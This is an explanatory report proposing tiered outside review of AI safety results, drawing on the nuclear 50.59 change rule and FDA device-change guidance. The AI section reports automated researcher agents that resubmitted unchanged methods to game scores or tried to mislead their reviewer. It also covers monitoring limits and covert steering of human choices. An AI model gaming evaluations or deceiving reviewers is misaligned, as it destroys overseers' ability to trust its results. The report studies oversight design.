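# Tiered review of AI safety results: sending only decision-critical findings for prior approval

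## What is tiered review of AI safety results, and why would anyone want it?

Companies that build the most capable AI models also study their safety, including whether they deceive users, whether they help people attack computer systems, and whether their safeguards work. The results inform major decisions, such as whether to release a model or let it work with less supervision. For most of the field's history, people did this research and their colleagues checked it. Now AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a code editor, run experiments, write tests and draft conclusions about the models that will replace them. People read a tiny share of what the agents do.

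Under tiered review, an AI developer sorts its own safety results against written criteria and keeps most of them in-house. It sends the few that a high-stakes decision depends on to an outside body, and may not rely on them until that body accepts them. US nuclear plants and medical device makers already sort their own changes in roughly this way. For AI, tiered review is still only an idea based on those precedents.

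### How much AI does, and how much people read

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude, its family of models, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), written for Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, presents the figure alongside other companies' disclosures.

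"Led" here refers to the second-highest level on a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI. At this level, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a human supervises, corrects course and approves the output. Anthropic rated none of the research it measured as fully autonomous, the top level. It rated more than 90% of the work at or above "AI collaborates", the level where the AI does large chunks under close human direction.

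By definition, a human approves the output counted in the 26%, so the figure doesn't measure unchecked work. It is also Anthropic's measurement of itself, and it combines safety research with everything else the company does to build models. The human approval may be superficial. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that a person can approve an output without understanding it. It quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It reports that in leading open-source AI projects, the volume of code had risen while human review comments per line had fallen.

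The figures on human reading are starker and easier to misread. Anthropic's automated monitors flag one or two of every thousand transcripts of agents' work, or about 100,000 a week, and people read about 50 of those. From this, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, which means people read at most one in a million. They infer that people review between 0.001% and 0.01% of OpenAI's internal coding sessions, and they put the share across the industry at "less than 0.01%".

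That percentage depends partly on Apollo's own estimate of the total, and the Anthropic part covers only the company's most-used internal platform. More importantly, these reviewers look for misbehaviour, such as an agent dodging a restriction, and don't check whether research conclusions are correct. The count also leaves out a scientist who reads her agents' write-up closely before using it. Neither company's figure measures what would matter most here, the share of safety conclusions that a competent person checked before somebody relied on them.

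Pistillo and colleagues found that senior staff and safety committees still make go/no-go decisions, such as whether to approve a costly training run or deploy a model. But AI agents now generate test data and summarise and analyse evaluation findings, so these committees can end up relying on evidence that hardly anyone has examined.

### An experiment with automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an example of such research from August 2026. The experiment covered ten known ways in which models misbehave, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to retrain a small open model so that it misbehaved less. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a method,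 wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any result, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It kept trying for up to 48 hours.

The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. For each benchmark *b*, with a perfect score of 1,

closed(*b*) = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.70 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed over three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified. One further benchmark stayed hidden from the agents throughout.

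On that hidden benchmark, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on all ten failures. The selected methods kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

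The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans got one attempt and could not revise it after seeing a score, whereas the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts, which inflates it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved safety and passed the check on general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. The experiment does show that agents search well when they have a score to improve, but not whether they would beat the same researchers given 150 tries each. Starting the agents from a human's idea did not change how well they did.

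How these results were checked matters for tiered review. The agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could inspect by rerunning them, so other AI systems did most of the checking. A monitor running on the same Claude model read each method's code before it ran, and after the runs another monitor searched the agents' transcripts for cheating. The second monitor found 39 cases (2.4%). In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, and in eight, an agent had tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported method. That is somewhat reassuring, but the 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor noticed, and the agents were not trying hard to hide it.

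This setting was also favorable because benchmarks measured what worked. Chen and colleagues cite the argument that people can miss an automated researcher's errors in research that no benchmark can score.

They then tried something closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. If a finding about flattery in a tiny open model is wrong, the error wastes some computing time. But if a developer used a finding like the Sonnet one to justify skipping part of its usual alignment training before a release, which Chen and colleagues do not suggest, an error could affect everyone who used the model.

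### The terms

A *result* is any finding from AI safety research, such as an evaluation score, an experiment's conclusion or an argument that a safeguard works. A result is *decision-critical* if a high-stakes decision, such as whether to train a model, deploy it or loosen oversight of it, would change if the result were wrong. It doesn't matter how difficult or novel the result is. A routine test showing that a model cannot help with a cyberattack is decision-critical if the company would otherwise have held the model back, but a surprising discovery about a model's inner workings is not if no decision depends on it.

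*Prior approval* means that an outside body must accept a result before the developer may act on it. *Self-screening* means that the developer uses written criteria to judge whether a result needs prior approval. *Auditing after the fact* means examining a result once the developer is relying on it.

*Outside review* is any examination by people independent of the developer, whether or not they can block anything, so it is broader than prior approval. For example, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company has begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access like an employee's, and that METR will publish its risk assessments.

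### Why not check everything?

Suppose a laboratory's AI agents produce 1,000 safety results a month, and an outside panel can examine 20 of them in depth. Both numbers are made up, though 1,000 is not far-fetched given that a single experiment yielded 1,601 methods.

Suppose a laboratory produces 1,000 results in a month, every result needs prior approval, and a panel takes one working day to review each in depth. At the end of the month 980 results would be waiting, and the last would wait another 49 months even if the laboratory produced nothing more. A fix for a dangerous flaw would wait in the same queue as everything else. The panel could instead review all 1,000 within the month, but it would have under ten minutes for each and would lean on whatever summary the agents supplied. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents were covertly told to favour one option and people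 chose that option 86% of the time, though this is weak evidence without knowing how often they would have chosen it anyway. There would also be intense pressure to drop the approval rule. By Anthropic's account, Claude sessions already spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input.

If the laboratory acts on its results at once and the panel audits them afterwards, nothing is delayed, and the prospect of an audit probably makes people more careful. But the panel can still review only 20 results a month. If five of the 1,000 results are decision-critical and the panel picks at random, it has about a one-in-ten chance of reviewing any of them. To review the important ones first, somebody would have to sort the results by importance, which is already half of tiered review.

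The other problem with auditing is that it can come too late. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR in October, assessing a report from August. They worked from that report alone and called their review relatively lightweight. Two months is quick for a careful outside review, but far too slow if a laboratory has meanwhile used a faulty result to train its next model. Bodkin and colleagues note that flaws which reach a trained model are costly to fix, since the developer has to retrain, and may be impossible to detect. Even a fast response may not stop a problem immediately. In one OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, yet the run continued for another two and a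 half hours.

Tiered review uses the 20 slots for results where an error would do the most damage. In the invented laboratory, staff screen all 1,000 results. Perhaps 15 go to the *upper tier*, where the panel must approve them before anyone acts on them. The laboratory uses the other 985, the *lower tier*, straight away. The panel can use its remaining five slots to audit the lower tier.

Tiered review depends on sorting results correctly. Sending the panel a trivial result wastes a review slot, and keeping a decision-critical result in the lower tier defeats the purpose. The developer sorts first and usually wants to go ahead. Self-screening is easier than full review, because judging whether an error would matter takes less work than finding out whether there is one. The main question about the scheme is whether a company can screen its own results honestly and well thousands of times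 a year.

The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI avoid that dependence. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as a completed experiment and its conclusions, and question the people responsible without letting them use AI. If those people cannot explain the work, they must pause it, along with any release that depends on it, until they can. Because the auditors choose what to examine, a developer cannot keep a result from them by labelling it minor. But the audits test whether people understand a result, not whether it is true, and any result the auditors don't choose goes into use unexamined. Tiered review would cover every result that the developer recognises as decision-critical. Nuclear and medical device companies have long done this kind of sorting themselves, under rules that specify when they must ask for approval first.

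## How does the nuclear rule 10 CFR 50.59 let a plant approve its own changes?

Every US nuclear plant runs under a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal reactor safety regulator. Since 1962, the federal regulation 10 CFR 50.59 has let the licence holder make many changes to the plant without the NRC's prior approval. The licence holder checks each proposed change against written criteria. If the change meets any of them, the licence holder must get the NRC to approve a licence amendment first. Otherwise, it makes the change and keeps a record.

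The regulation, which the government publishes online as eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, is only about a thousand words long. Engineers get most of the working detail from the NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), a set of instructions for inspectors, and NEI 96-07, a handbook from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. Most plants base their procedures on the handbook. The NRC endorsed it in Regulatory Guide 1.187, so a plant that follows it can expect the agency to accept its approach.

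### The baseline document

The company judges each proposed change against the plant's final safety analysis report, which it writes to obtain its licence and must keep up to date. The report describes the plant's equipment and procedures, the limits they must work within, and the analyses showing that the plant would withstand accidents such as a burst cooling pipe.

The regulation counts those analyses as part of the plant, so engineers who redo a calculation without touching any hardware may still have changed the "facility as described" in the report. When the company evaluates a new proposal, it must also account for every change made since the report's last formal update.

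Staff sometimes discover that the plant never matched its report, or stopped matching it because of a mistake. Unless they change the plant to match the report, they must evaluate the mismatch through the same steps as a deliberate change. The NRC notes that a good evaluation often also draws on the agency's past safety reviews, its correspondence with the company and accident analyses that the report leaves out.

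### Is it a change, and could it do harm?

Some proposals are not assessed against the criteria because another regulation governs them. Emergency plans and quality assurance programmes have their own change procedures, for example, and a separate rule covers maintenance. The NRC suggests telling maintenance from a change by considering whether the plant will return to the same configuration afterwards. Temporary alterations that support maintenance also fall outside 50.59, unless the company expects them to stay in place for more than 90 days while the plant is producing power.

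Companies could abuse the maintenance exemption. Pietrangelo (1999) lists the NRC's objections to an earlier draft of the revised handbook, including that a company might load a new type of reactor fuel and call it maintenance on the core. The draft he sent the agency for the Nuclear Energy Institute ruled that out.

For everything else, the first question is whether the proposal counts as a "change". The regulation defines a change as a modification, addition or removal that affects a design function (a job the safety analysis relies on equipment to do), the way operators perform or control that function, or an evaluation showing that the equipment will do its job. Correcting a typing error in the report affects none of these, so it is not a change.

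Engineers then screen the proposal for adverse effects, such as a loss of capacity or reliability. If they find no effect, or only beneficial ones, they don't need to write a full evaluation. If they can't rule out an adverse effect, they must write the evaluation, and they consider the size of the effect only at that stage. Self-screening in the wider sense includes both the screen and the evaluation.

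Indirect effects are easy to miss at this stage. If a company connects new equipment to a cooling system, the added heat could leave the system unable to cool a safety pump, even if the new equipment has nothing to do with safety. The NRC warns that engineers who only search the report for the name of the equipment may overlook such links.

Before applying the eight criteria, the company also checks whether the proposal would require a change to the plant's technical specifications, which are binding licence conditions such as how long the plant may run with a safety pump out of service. If it would, the company needs a licence amendment anyway and has no reason to work through the criteria.

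### The eight criteria

The company needs an amendment if the change would do any of the following:

1. make an accident that the report already analyses more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of important safety equipment, of a kind the report already analyses, more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of an analysed accident more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of an analysed malfunction more than minimally worse;
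5. create the possibility of a different type of accident from any in the report;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction of important safety equipment with a different result from any in the report;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the metal cladding around the fuel;
8. depart from a method of evaluation that the report uses to establish the plant's design limits or to show that it is safe.

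A company can't trade one criterion against another. A modification that makes an accident more likely but its consequences milder still meets the first criterion. Engineers also can't combine an improvement with an unrelated change for the worse and evaluate the net effect. They may evaluate changes together only if the changes depend on each other to work.

For the seventh criterion, the company has to identify which quantities count as limits. In the draft handbook, the gas pressure inside the fuel rods counts because it directly affects whether the cladding holds. Burn-up, the amount of energy that operators extract from the fuel, doesn't count, so a company that wants to raise it has to check whether the gas pressure would go over its limit.

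### What counts as "more than minimal"

For accident frequency, the NRC's test is whether a change causes a "discernible, attributable increase". An engineer needs some reason to expect more accidents, such as a change that weakens the reactor's cooling system or makes heat harder to remove, and an imagined link isn't enough. A company also can't call an increase "minimal" to excuse breaking another safety requirement.

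Under the handbook's numerical guide, an increase in the likelihood of an equipment malfunction counts as minimal if the likelihood no more than doubles. A part that fails once in 10,000 demands could therefore come to fail once in 5,000. The guide was ambiguous about which level of equipment it covered. A breaker is part of a diesel generator, which is part of an emergency power system, and doubling the breaker's failure rate doesn't double the system's. The NRC called the factor reasonable for a single component and pressed the industry to state the level at which it applied. The revised draft applies it to the component if the change affects one component, and to a whole train (one of several duplicate sets of equipment) if the change affects the duplicates.

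Consequences here mean radiation doses, and the guide is a tenth of the remaining room below the regulatory limit:

new dose ≤ current dose + 0.1 × (regulatory limit − current dose).

If the limit were 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the current analysis gave 15, the company could let the dose rise to 16 without asking the NRC. If the current analysis gave 24, the dose could rise only to 24.1. The new dose must also stay within the guideline that NRC reviewers use for that type of accident, which may be stricter than the limit.

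These numbers make the sorting more consistent, but somebody still has to use judgement to estimate how often a new part will fail. That is especially hard for software. In its comments on the draft, the NRC described the reliability of digital systems as extremely difficult to quantify.

### The eighth criterion: changing how safety is shown

The eighth criterion concerns the evidence for a plant's safety, which makes it the closest of the eight to a rule about research findings such as AI safety results. Under this criterion, a plant can need approval when its engineers want to calculate its safety differently, even if nothing physical changes.

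Under the regulation, engineers can alter part of an existing method, such as an assumption or an input, without approval as long as the results are "conservative or essentially the same". They need approval to replace the method with a different one, unless the NRC has already accepted the new method for that purpose.

"Conservative" means that the new result makes the plant look less safe. In an invented example, the report calculates that pressure inside the containment, the heavy building around the reactor, would peak at 50 pounds per square inch after an accident, and the design limit is 60. If engineers revise an assumption and get 52, the company may adopt the revision without asking, since it leaves less room below the limit. If they get 45, the company needs an amendment, because the plant would gain 5 pounds per square inch of apparent safety margin with no physical improvement.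 The company could later use up that margin with a modification that really did raise the pressure.

A result of 49.8 would probably count as essentially the same. In the draft handbook's example, engineers moved a calculation from a mainframe to a workstation and got answers that differed by less than 1%, within the margin of error for that type of calculation.

The regulation is strictest when new evidence makes a plant look safer. In 1999 the NRC said it wanted to allow "only a small degree of flexibility" for results that moved in this non-conservative direction, because it had relied on the caution built into the original methods when it granted the licences.

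NRC staff had also pointed out, in a 1997 paper, that engineers can't judge a hardware change by comparing the old method's result with a new method's. Suppose the old method gives a pressure of 50 for the existing plant and a new method gives 48 for the modified plant. The modification seems to lower the pressure by two units, but if the new method would have given 43 for the existing plant, the modification raised the pressure by five units and the change of method hid the increase. The staff's solution was to use the same valid method to analyze the plant before and after the change.

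The industry and the regulator disagreed about which methods the criterion covered. An early draft of the handbook would have exempted methods that a plant's report mentioned without describing. The NRC rejected this exemption because the reports rarely describe their methods fully. In the revised draft, the criterion covers a method if the report names it as the one used for a specific analysis. Engineers may still update a computer program without a full evaluation if they stay within the conditions the NRC set when it accepted the program.

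### One change, two outcomes

The draft handbook uses an ordinary upgrade as an example. A plant's feedwater control system regulates the flow of water that is boiled into steam for the turbine. Many plants have analogue systems, which a company may want to replace with digital controllers. The invented plant described here has two feedwater trains, each with its own controller. Its safety analysis report assumes that a controller can fail by calling for maximum flow, calling for minimum flow, or freezing at its current setting, and it analyses the failure of one train at a time.

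Suppose the upgrade from analogue circuits to software leaves the technical specifications as they are. It counts as a change because it affects how the plant controls a design function. It isn't maintenance, because the plant won't return to its old configuration. Software can fail in ways that analogue circuits can't, so the engineers can't rule out an adverse effect and must write an evaluation.

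The engineers find from the supplier's records that the new controllers fail less often than the old ones, so the upgrade doesn't meet the criteria on accident frequency and the likelihood of a malfunction. Radiation doses stay the same because the accident analyses already assume a failed controller. The engineers find no new type of accident. The new parts can fail for new reasons, but every failure the engineers can find ends in maximum flow, minimum flow or a frozen setting. Those results aren't new, so the change doesn't meet the sixth criterion, which covers malfunctions with new results. The upgrade also alters no barrier limit or method of evaluation. Because the change meets none of the criteria, the company approves it itself.

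Now suppose that, to save money, the company runs both trains from one digital unit. A single software fault could send maximum flow through both trains at once, an event the report doesn't analyse. If the engineers judge such a fault credible, and its result falls outside those in the report, the change meets the sixth criterion and the company must apply for an amendment. This holds even if the new unit is more reliable than the two old controllers, because a lower failure rate doesn't offset the possibility of a new result.

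While a company waits for the NRC to approve a modification, it may install and test the modification, provided that the installation and tests don't themselves need approval. The NRC accepted this argument from the industry in *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice that introduced the present version of the regulation. The company takes the risk that the NRC will refuse, in which case it has to alter the modification or do without it.

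The two versions differ in one design choice and one engineering judgement about whether a shared fault is credible. The company's engineers make that judgement, and if they wrongly decide the fault is not credible, the NRC never receives an application. Critics raised this problem about San Onofre in California, where the operator replaced the steam generators largely under 50.59 and one of them later leaked.

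### Records and the report to the regulator

For every change it makes under the regulation, the company must keep a written evaluation explaining why the change needed no licence amendment. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and records of changed procedures, tests and experiments for five years. NRC inspectors can read them on site.

At least once every 24 months, the company also sends the NRC a report that briefly describes each change and summarizes its evaluation. A change can therefore be in service for almost two years before the company reports it. If engineers decide at the screening step that a proposal doesn't affect a design function, it isn't a change under the regulation's definition, and the company doesn't have to report it.

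### Why the NRC rewrote the rule in 1999

Under the earlier version, issued in 1962 and revised in 1968, a plant could not approve its own change if the change involved an "unreviewed safety question". A change involved one if the probability or consequences of an accident or malfunction in the report "may be increased", if a different type of accident or malfunction "may be created", or if the change reduced the margin of safety behind a technical specification.

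Read literally, this was a very strict test. Because of the word "may", the company had to prove that an increase could not happen, and no increase was too small to count. Almost any modification to a complicated plant could conceivably raise some probability slightly. In practice, companies applied the test inconsistently. The issue became urgent after the NRC found in the mid-1990s that some plants, most notoriously Millstone in Connecticut, had strayed from their own safety analysis reports.

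The NRC proposed a new version of the rule in October 1998, received comments from 60 organisations and individuals, and published the final text a year later. Of the commenters who did not simply endorse the Nuclear Energy Institute's response, most supported revising the rule. A few thought the agency could leave the regulation alone and endorse the industry's handbook instead.

"More than minimal" replaced "may be increased". The NRC said the change was meant to give companies some limited flexibility and make the requirements clearer. Under its 2001 guidance, there must be some reason to conclude that a malfunction has become more likely, and the company no longer has to prove that it could not have. The Atomic Energy Act, which is the legal basis for the rule, requires an amendment for *significant* changes, and the NRC has wide discretion over where to draw that line.

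The seventh and eighth criteria replaced the old test on the margin of safety. A margin is the distance between a limit and a calculated result, so a company can shrink it by moving the limit or by changing the calculation. The new criteria cover both kinds of change directly.

The NRC also dropped the phrase "unreviewed safety question" because it confused whether a change needed approval with whether it was safe. A safe change could still need approval. The criteria identify changes that might affect the basis on which the NRC licensed the plant, so that NRC staff can confirm they are safe before the plant makes them. An engineer who submits a change isn't admitting that it is dangerous, and a company that saw submission as such an admission would have a reason to keep these changes to itself.

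### The changes of 2026

The criteria assume a plant whose report lists particular accidents and analyses each one. Developers of some new reactor designs rely far more on probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often each chain of failures would occur and how much harm it would do, so a test about accidents "previously evaluated" may not suit these designs. In June 2026 the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.261, which endorses an industry method called NEI 22-05 as an alternative to the 50.59 criteria for such plants. According to the Federal Register notice, a company must still request an exemption from the regulation to use the method, so the NRC has to agree before the company starts sorting changes by it.

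On 1 July the NRC (2026) proposed a much larger package, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which includes two amendments to 50.59. The proposal followed a presidential order of May 2025 to overhaul the agency's regulations.

The first would let companies use probabilistic risk assessment to show that an increase under the first two criteria is no more than minimal. In 1999 the agency had declined to allow this, while expecting that it might one day. The assessment would have to cover the change fully, and the NRC would have to have accepted the company's risk model in an earlier application. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the experts who advise the NRC, gives the proposed thresholds:

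| Measure | Largest increase from one change, per reactor-year | Ceiling for the plant, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage frequency (how often the fuel would suffer severe damage) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Large early release frequency (how often much radioactivity would escape before people nearby could get away) | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ |

The first figure amounts to one additional core-damage accident in two million years of operation. These measures apply to the whole plant, so they avoid the handbook's difficulty with breakers and diesel generators. Doubling a part's failure rate could exceed the threshold if the part is vital, but would add almost nothing to core damage frequency if the part hardly matters. The new route would be optional, however, so a company could use whichever test allowed a change without prior approval. The amendment could therefore only increase the number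 of changes that companies approve themselves.

Companies using this route would also have to show that the plant kept its safety margins and its defence in depth (several independent layers of protection). The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the package but thought the draft guidance on this point was thin. Deciding whether a plant has kept enough of either takes a lot of judgement. NRC staff currently check that judgement when they review amendments that rely on risk estimates, but under the proposal nobody outside the company would check it beforehand. The committee advised the NRC to focus its early audits of what it called "self-approvals" on these assessments, and to adjust the guidance accordingly.

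The second amendment concerns the eighth criterion. Computer models have improved greatly since many plants wrote their safety analyses, and the NRC now thinks the criterion discourages companies from adopting better ones. Under the proposal, a company could set up a programme for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification, which means checking that a model solves its equations correctly, comparing its predictions with real measurements, and estimating how large its errors might be. Once the NRC had approved the programme for a given method, the company could change that method without further approval if the new version met the programme's standards.

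The agency would then approve a company's process for establishing trust in its models, rather than the models themselves, as it does now. It would not accept a single generic programme for every method, because the physics and the uncertainties differ too much between methods. The advisory committee noted that companies could use the programme for models of low or medium risk, with more rigorous checks where an error would matter more. The committee questioned how useful the programme would be for new types of reactor, which have little operating data to test a model against. In its notice, the NRC presents that lack of data as a reason for the programme, because developers of new reactors could update their methods as measurements came in, without a full review each time.

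None of this was in force by the end of October 2026. *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (Nuclear News, 2026) reported that the public could comment until 31 August and that the NRC expected to publish the final rule in December. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported on 28 October that the first major reactor rule completed under the presidential order was a different one, about using test data from government demonstration projects. No report of a final rule on 50.59 had appeared by early December, so plants still sort their changes by the 1999 criteria.

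A separate proposal might affect what the regulator learns afterwards. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists reducing routine reporting and recordkeeping among the proposal's aims, but does not specify whether that includes the 24-month report.

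## How does the FDA sort medical devices and changes to them?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that regulates medicines and medical devices, divides devices into three classes by risk. The riskiest need extensive evidence before companies can sell them, and the simplest need no review. This system is only a partial precedent for tiered review, because the agency decides how much scrutiny each type of device gets and reviews most products of any complexity before they go on sale. Companies do most of their own sorting later, when they change a device that the FDA has already cleared.

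### Classes and routes to market

The FDA puts elastic bandages in class I, infusion pumps in class II and artificial heart valves in class III. A device's route to market depends on its class and on whether something similar is already on sale. Many class I devices and some class II devices are exempt from review, according to *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, a survey of 30 years of AI in medical devices.

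| Route | Typical devices | What the maker must show | FDA review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Many in class I, some in class II | Nothing before sale, though other rules still apply, such as those on labelling | None |
| 510(k) clearance | Class II devices similar to one already on sale | Substantial equivalence to the earlier device | 90 days |
| De Novo classification | New types of device with low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, given the controls for that type | Goal of 150 days |
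| Premarket approval | Class III | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness from the device's own evidence, usually including clinical trials | 180 days, or longer if outside advisers take part |

The 510(k) figure comes from the FDA's *510(k) Submission Programs*. The review clock stops while a company answers the agency's questions, so the real wait is often longer. The next five-year agreement between the FDA and the industry will aim for more consistent reviews rather than faster ones, according to *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency*, an article from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff.

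In a 510(k) submission, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the maker picks an earlier device, called the predicate, and argues that the new one is substantially equivalent to it. FDA reviewers first check that both devices have the same intended use. If the technology differs, they consider whether the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If they don't, the maker still has to show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one, and laboratory tests are often enough. Critics have long objected that the predicate may never have been thoroughly tested.

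A company seeking premarket approval can't rely on a predicate in this way. The FDA must also refuse approval if the company's manufacturing doesn't meet the quality rules, whereas it can normally withhold a 510(k) clearance for that reason only if the failings are likely to create a serious risk to health.

The De Novo route is for a device that has no predicate but isn't risky enough to belong in class III. If the FDA grants the request, it puts the new type of device in class I or II and can write special controls for it, such as a required performance test. Later makers can file a 510(k) that uses the first device as a predicate.

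A 510(k) is therefore a form of prior approval, though it is much lighter than premarket approval. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) found 1,247 devices on the FDA's list of AI-enabled products in December 2025, about 94% of which had come through the 510(k) route. Agency staff reviewed those devices before they went on sale, rather than leaving the makers to clear them by self-screening.

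The FDA assigns each type of device to a class, so a maker doesn't choose how much review its type needs. The maker does have some discretion in deciding which type its product belongs to, and one that wrongly decides its product is exempt may never hear from a reviewer. If an outside panel reviewing AI safety research copied the split between 510(k) and premarket approval, it would still have to look at every result, which is the workload that tiered review is supposed to remove.

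### When a company changes a cleared device

The closer precedent is 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), which covers changes to devices. A company needs a new 510(k) before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or a major change in the device's intended use. It can make smaller changes without one, documenting them under its own quality system. The company decides whether a change needs a new 510(k). According to an archived FDA web page from 2005, this was because the agency considered the holder of the clearance "best qualified" to judge.

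The FDA acknowledges that it and manufacturers have sometimes interpreted "could" and "significantly" differently. The agency published guidance in 1997 and replaced it in October 2017 with two companion documents. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) covers labels, materials and engineering, and the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) covers software. Neither is binding, and a company may use another method that satisfies the regulation.

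The general guidance starts with the company's intentions. A change intended to improve safety or effectiveness significantly, or to reduce a known risk, probably needs a new 510(k). Under the nuclear rule, by contrast, engineers can screen out a change that has only beneficial effects. The FDA's test covers significant effects in either direction, so a company that finds a much safer design has to wait for clearance before selling it. However, nobody outside the company has checked the claimed improvement, and a change meant to fix one problem can cause another.

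If the company isn't aiming for a significant improvement, it works through flowcharts for each kind of change. Whether a change needs a new 510(k) often depends on its direction. A company that relabels a single-use device as reusable probably needs one, but a company that relabels a reusable device as single-use probably doesn't, because the FDA already considered single use when it considered repeated use. A move from prescription to over-the-counter sale probably needs clearance, while the reverse probably doesn't. A company with clearance for three uses can usually drop one without a new 510(k).

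Where the flowcharts call for a risk assessment, the company looks for new hazards whose risk would be unacceptable without safeguards, and for significant changes to existing risks. It then tests the modified device. If the tests turn up anything unexpected, the company has to reconsider a decision not to submit the change for review. If the assessment shows that a change *could* significantly affect safety, the company must submit it even if every test goes well.

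The FDA also tells companies to judge simultaneous changes both separately and together, and to compare each new version with the device as the agency last cleared it, rather than with the previous version. Suppose the FDA cleared an infusion pump whose dose could be off by 2%, and three software updates each add half a percentage point. After the third update, the dose could be off by 3.5%, and the company has to assess the full 1.5-point increase. If the combined effect is significant, the company should submit the changes for review, even though no single update would have required it.

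### The letter to file

A company that decides against a submission must write down its reasons and keep them on file. This record is known in the industry as a "letter to file". The company doesn't submit it to the FDA, but must show it to an FDA investigator who asks for it. Since February 2026, the underlying quality rules have followed the international standard ISO 13485, which the agency considers substantially similar to its old requirements.

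Makers of 510(k) devices don't regularly report changes to the FDA the way nuclear plants report theirs to their regulator every 24 months. The FDA may find out about a change from an inspection or from the company's next 510(k), which should describe earlier changes as well as the one that prompted it. That 510(k) only needs the kind of detail that the first submission would have contained, so the FDA wouldn't expect it to mention a new resistor on a circuit board, for example.

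If a company plans several changes and only one needs clearance, it can make the others immediately, provided they work independently of that one. A minor correction therefore doesn't have to wait for a major redesign to be cleared.

### Five questions about software

For software, the guidance reduces the decision to five questions. A "yes" to either of the first two usually means a letter to file, and a "yes" to any of the others usually means a new 510(k).

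1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device?
2. Does it only return the device to the specification that the FDA last cleared?
3. Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared device doesn't already control effectively? (Question 3a)
4. Does it involve a new or modified safeguard against significant harm? (Question 3b)
5. Could it significantly affect clinical performance that is directly tied to the device's intended use? (Question 4)

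Significant harm means death, permanent impairment or an injury that needs professional treatment. Companies normally assess a risk by combining how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Software faults don't occur at random like failures of worn parts, so the FDA accepts that companies may be unable to estimate the probability. In that case, it tells them to go by severity alone. The NRC had similar trouble estimating the reliability of digital controllers.

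The answer to the second question depends on the cleared specification. In one pair of FDA examples, a laboratory analyser mistakenly merges new records with old ones. If the cause is a coding error, the company can fix it and document the change in a letter to file. If the cause is a badly worded requirement, and the fix changes the specification, the company must continue to the questions about risk. The patient faces much the same problem in both cases, but in the first the FDA has already accepted a description of the device working correctly.

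Another pair of examples concerns a surgical robot that stops when its position sensors disagree, and whose false alarms keep interrupting surgeons. One fix widens the distance that the instrument may travel after a fault. The manufacturer finds the new distance safe in its analysis, but the change still needs a new 510(k) because it loosens a safeguard against serious injury. The other fix calculates the movement more accurately and keeps the original distance, so the company can answer "no" and go on to the last question.

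Some software changes are hard to classify with these questions. A company that completely rewrites its core algorithm may need to submit the new version even if the company promises the same performance, because a rewrite can affect performance indirectly. The FDA also treats extensive changes to a company's test scripts as a possible sign that the software has changed more than the company thinks.

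### The Special 510(k)

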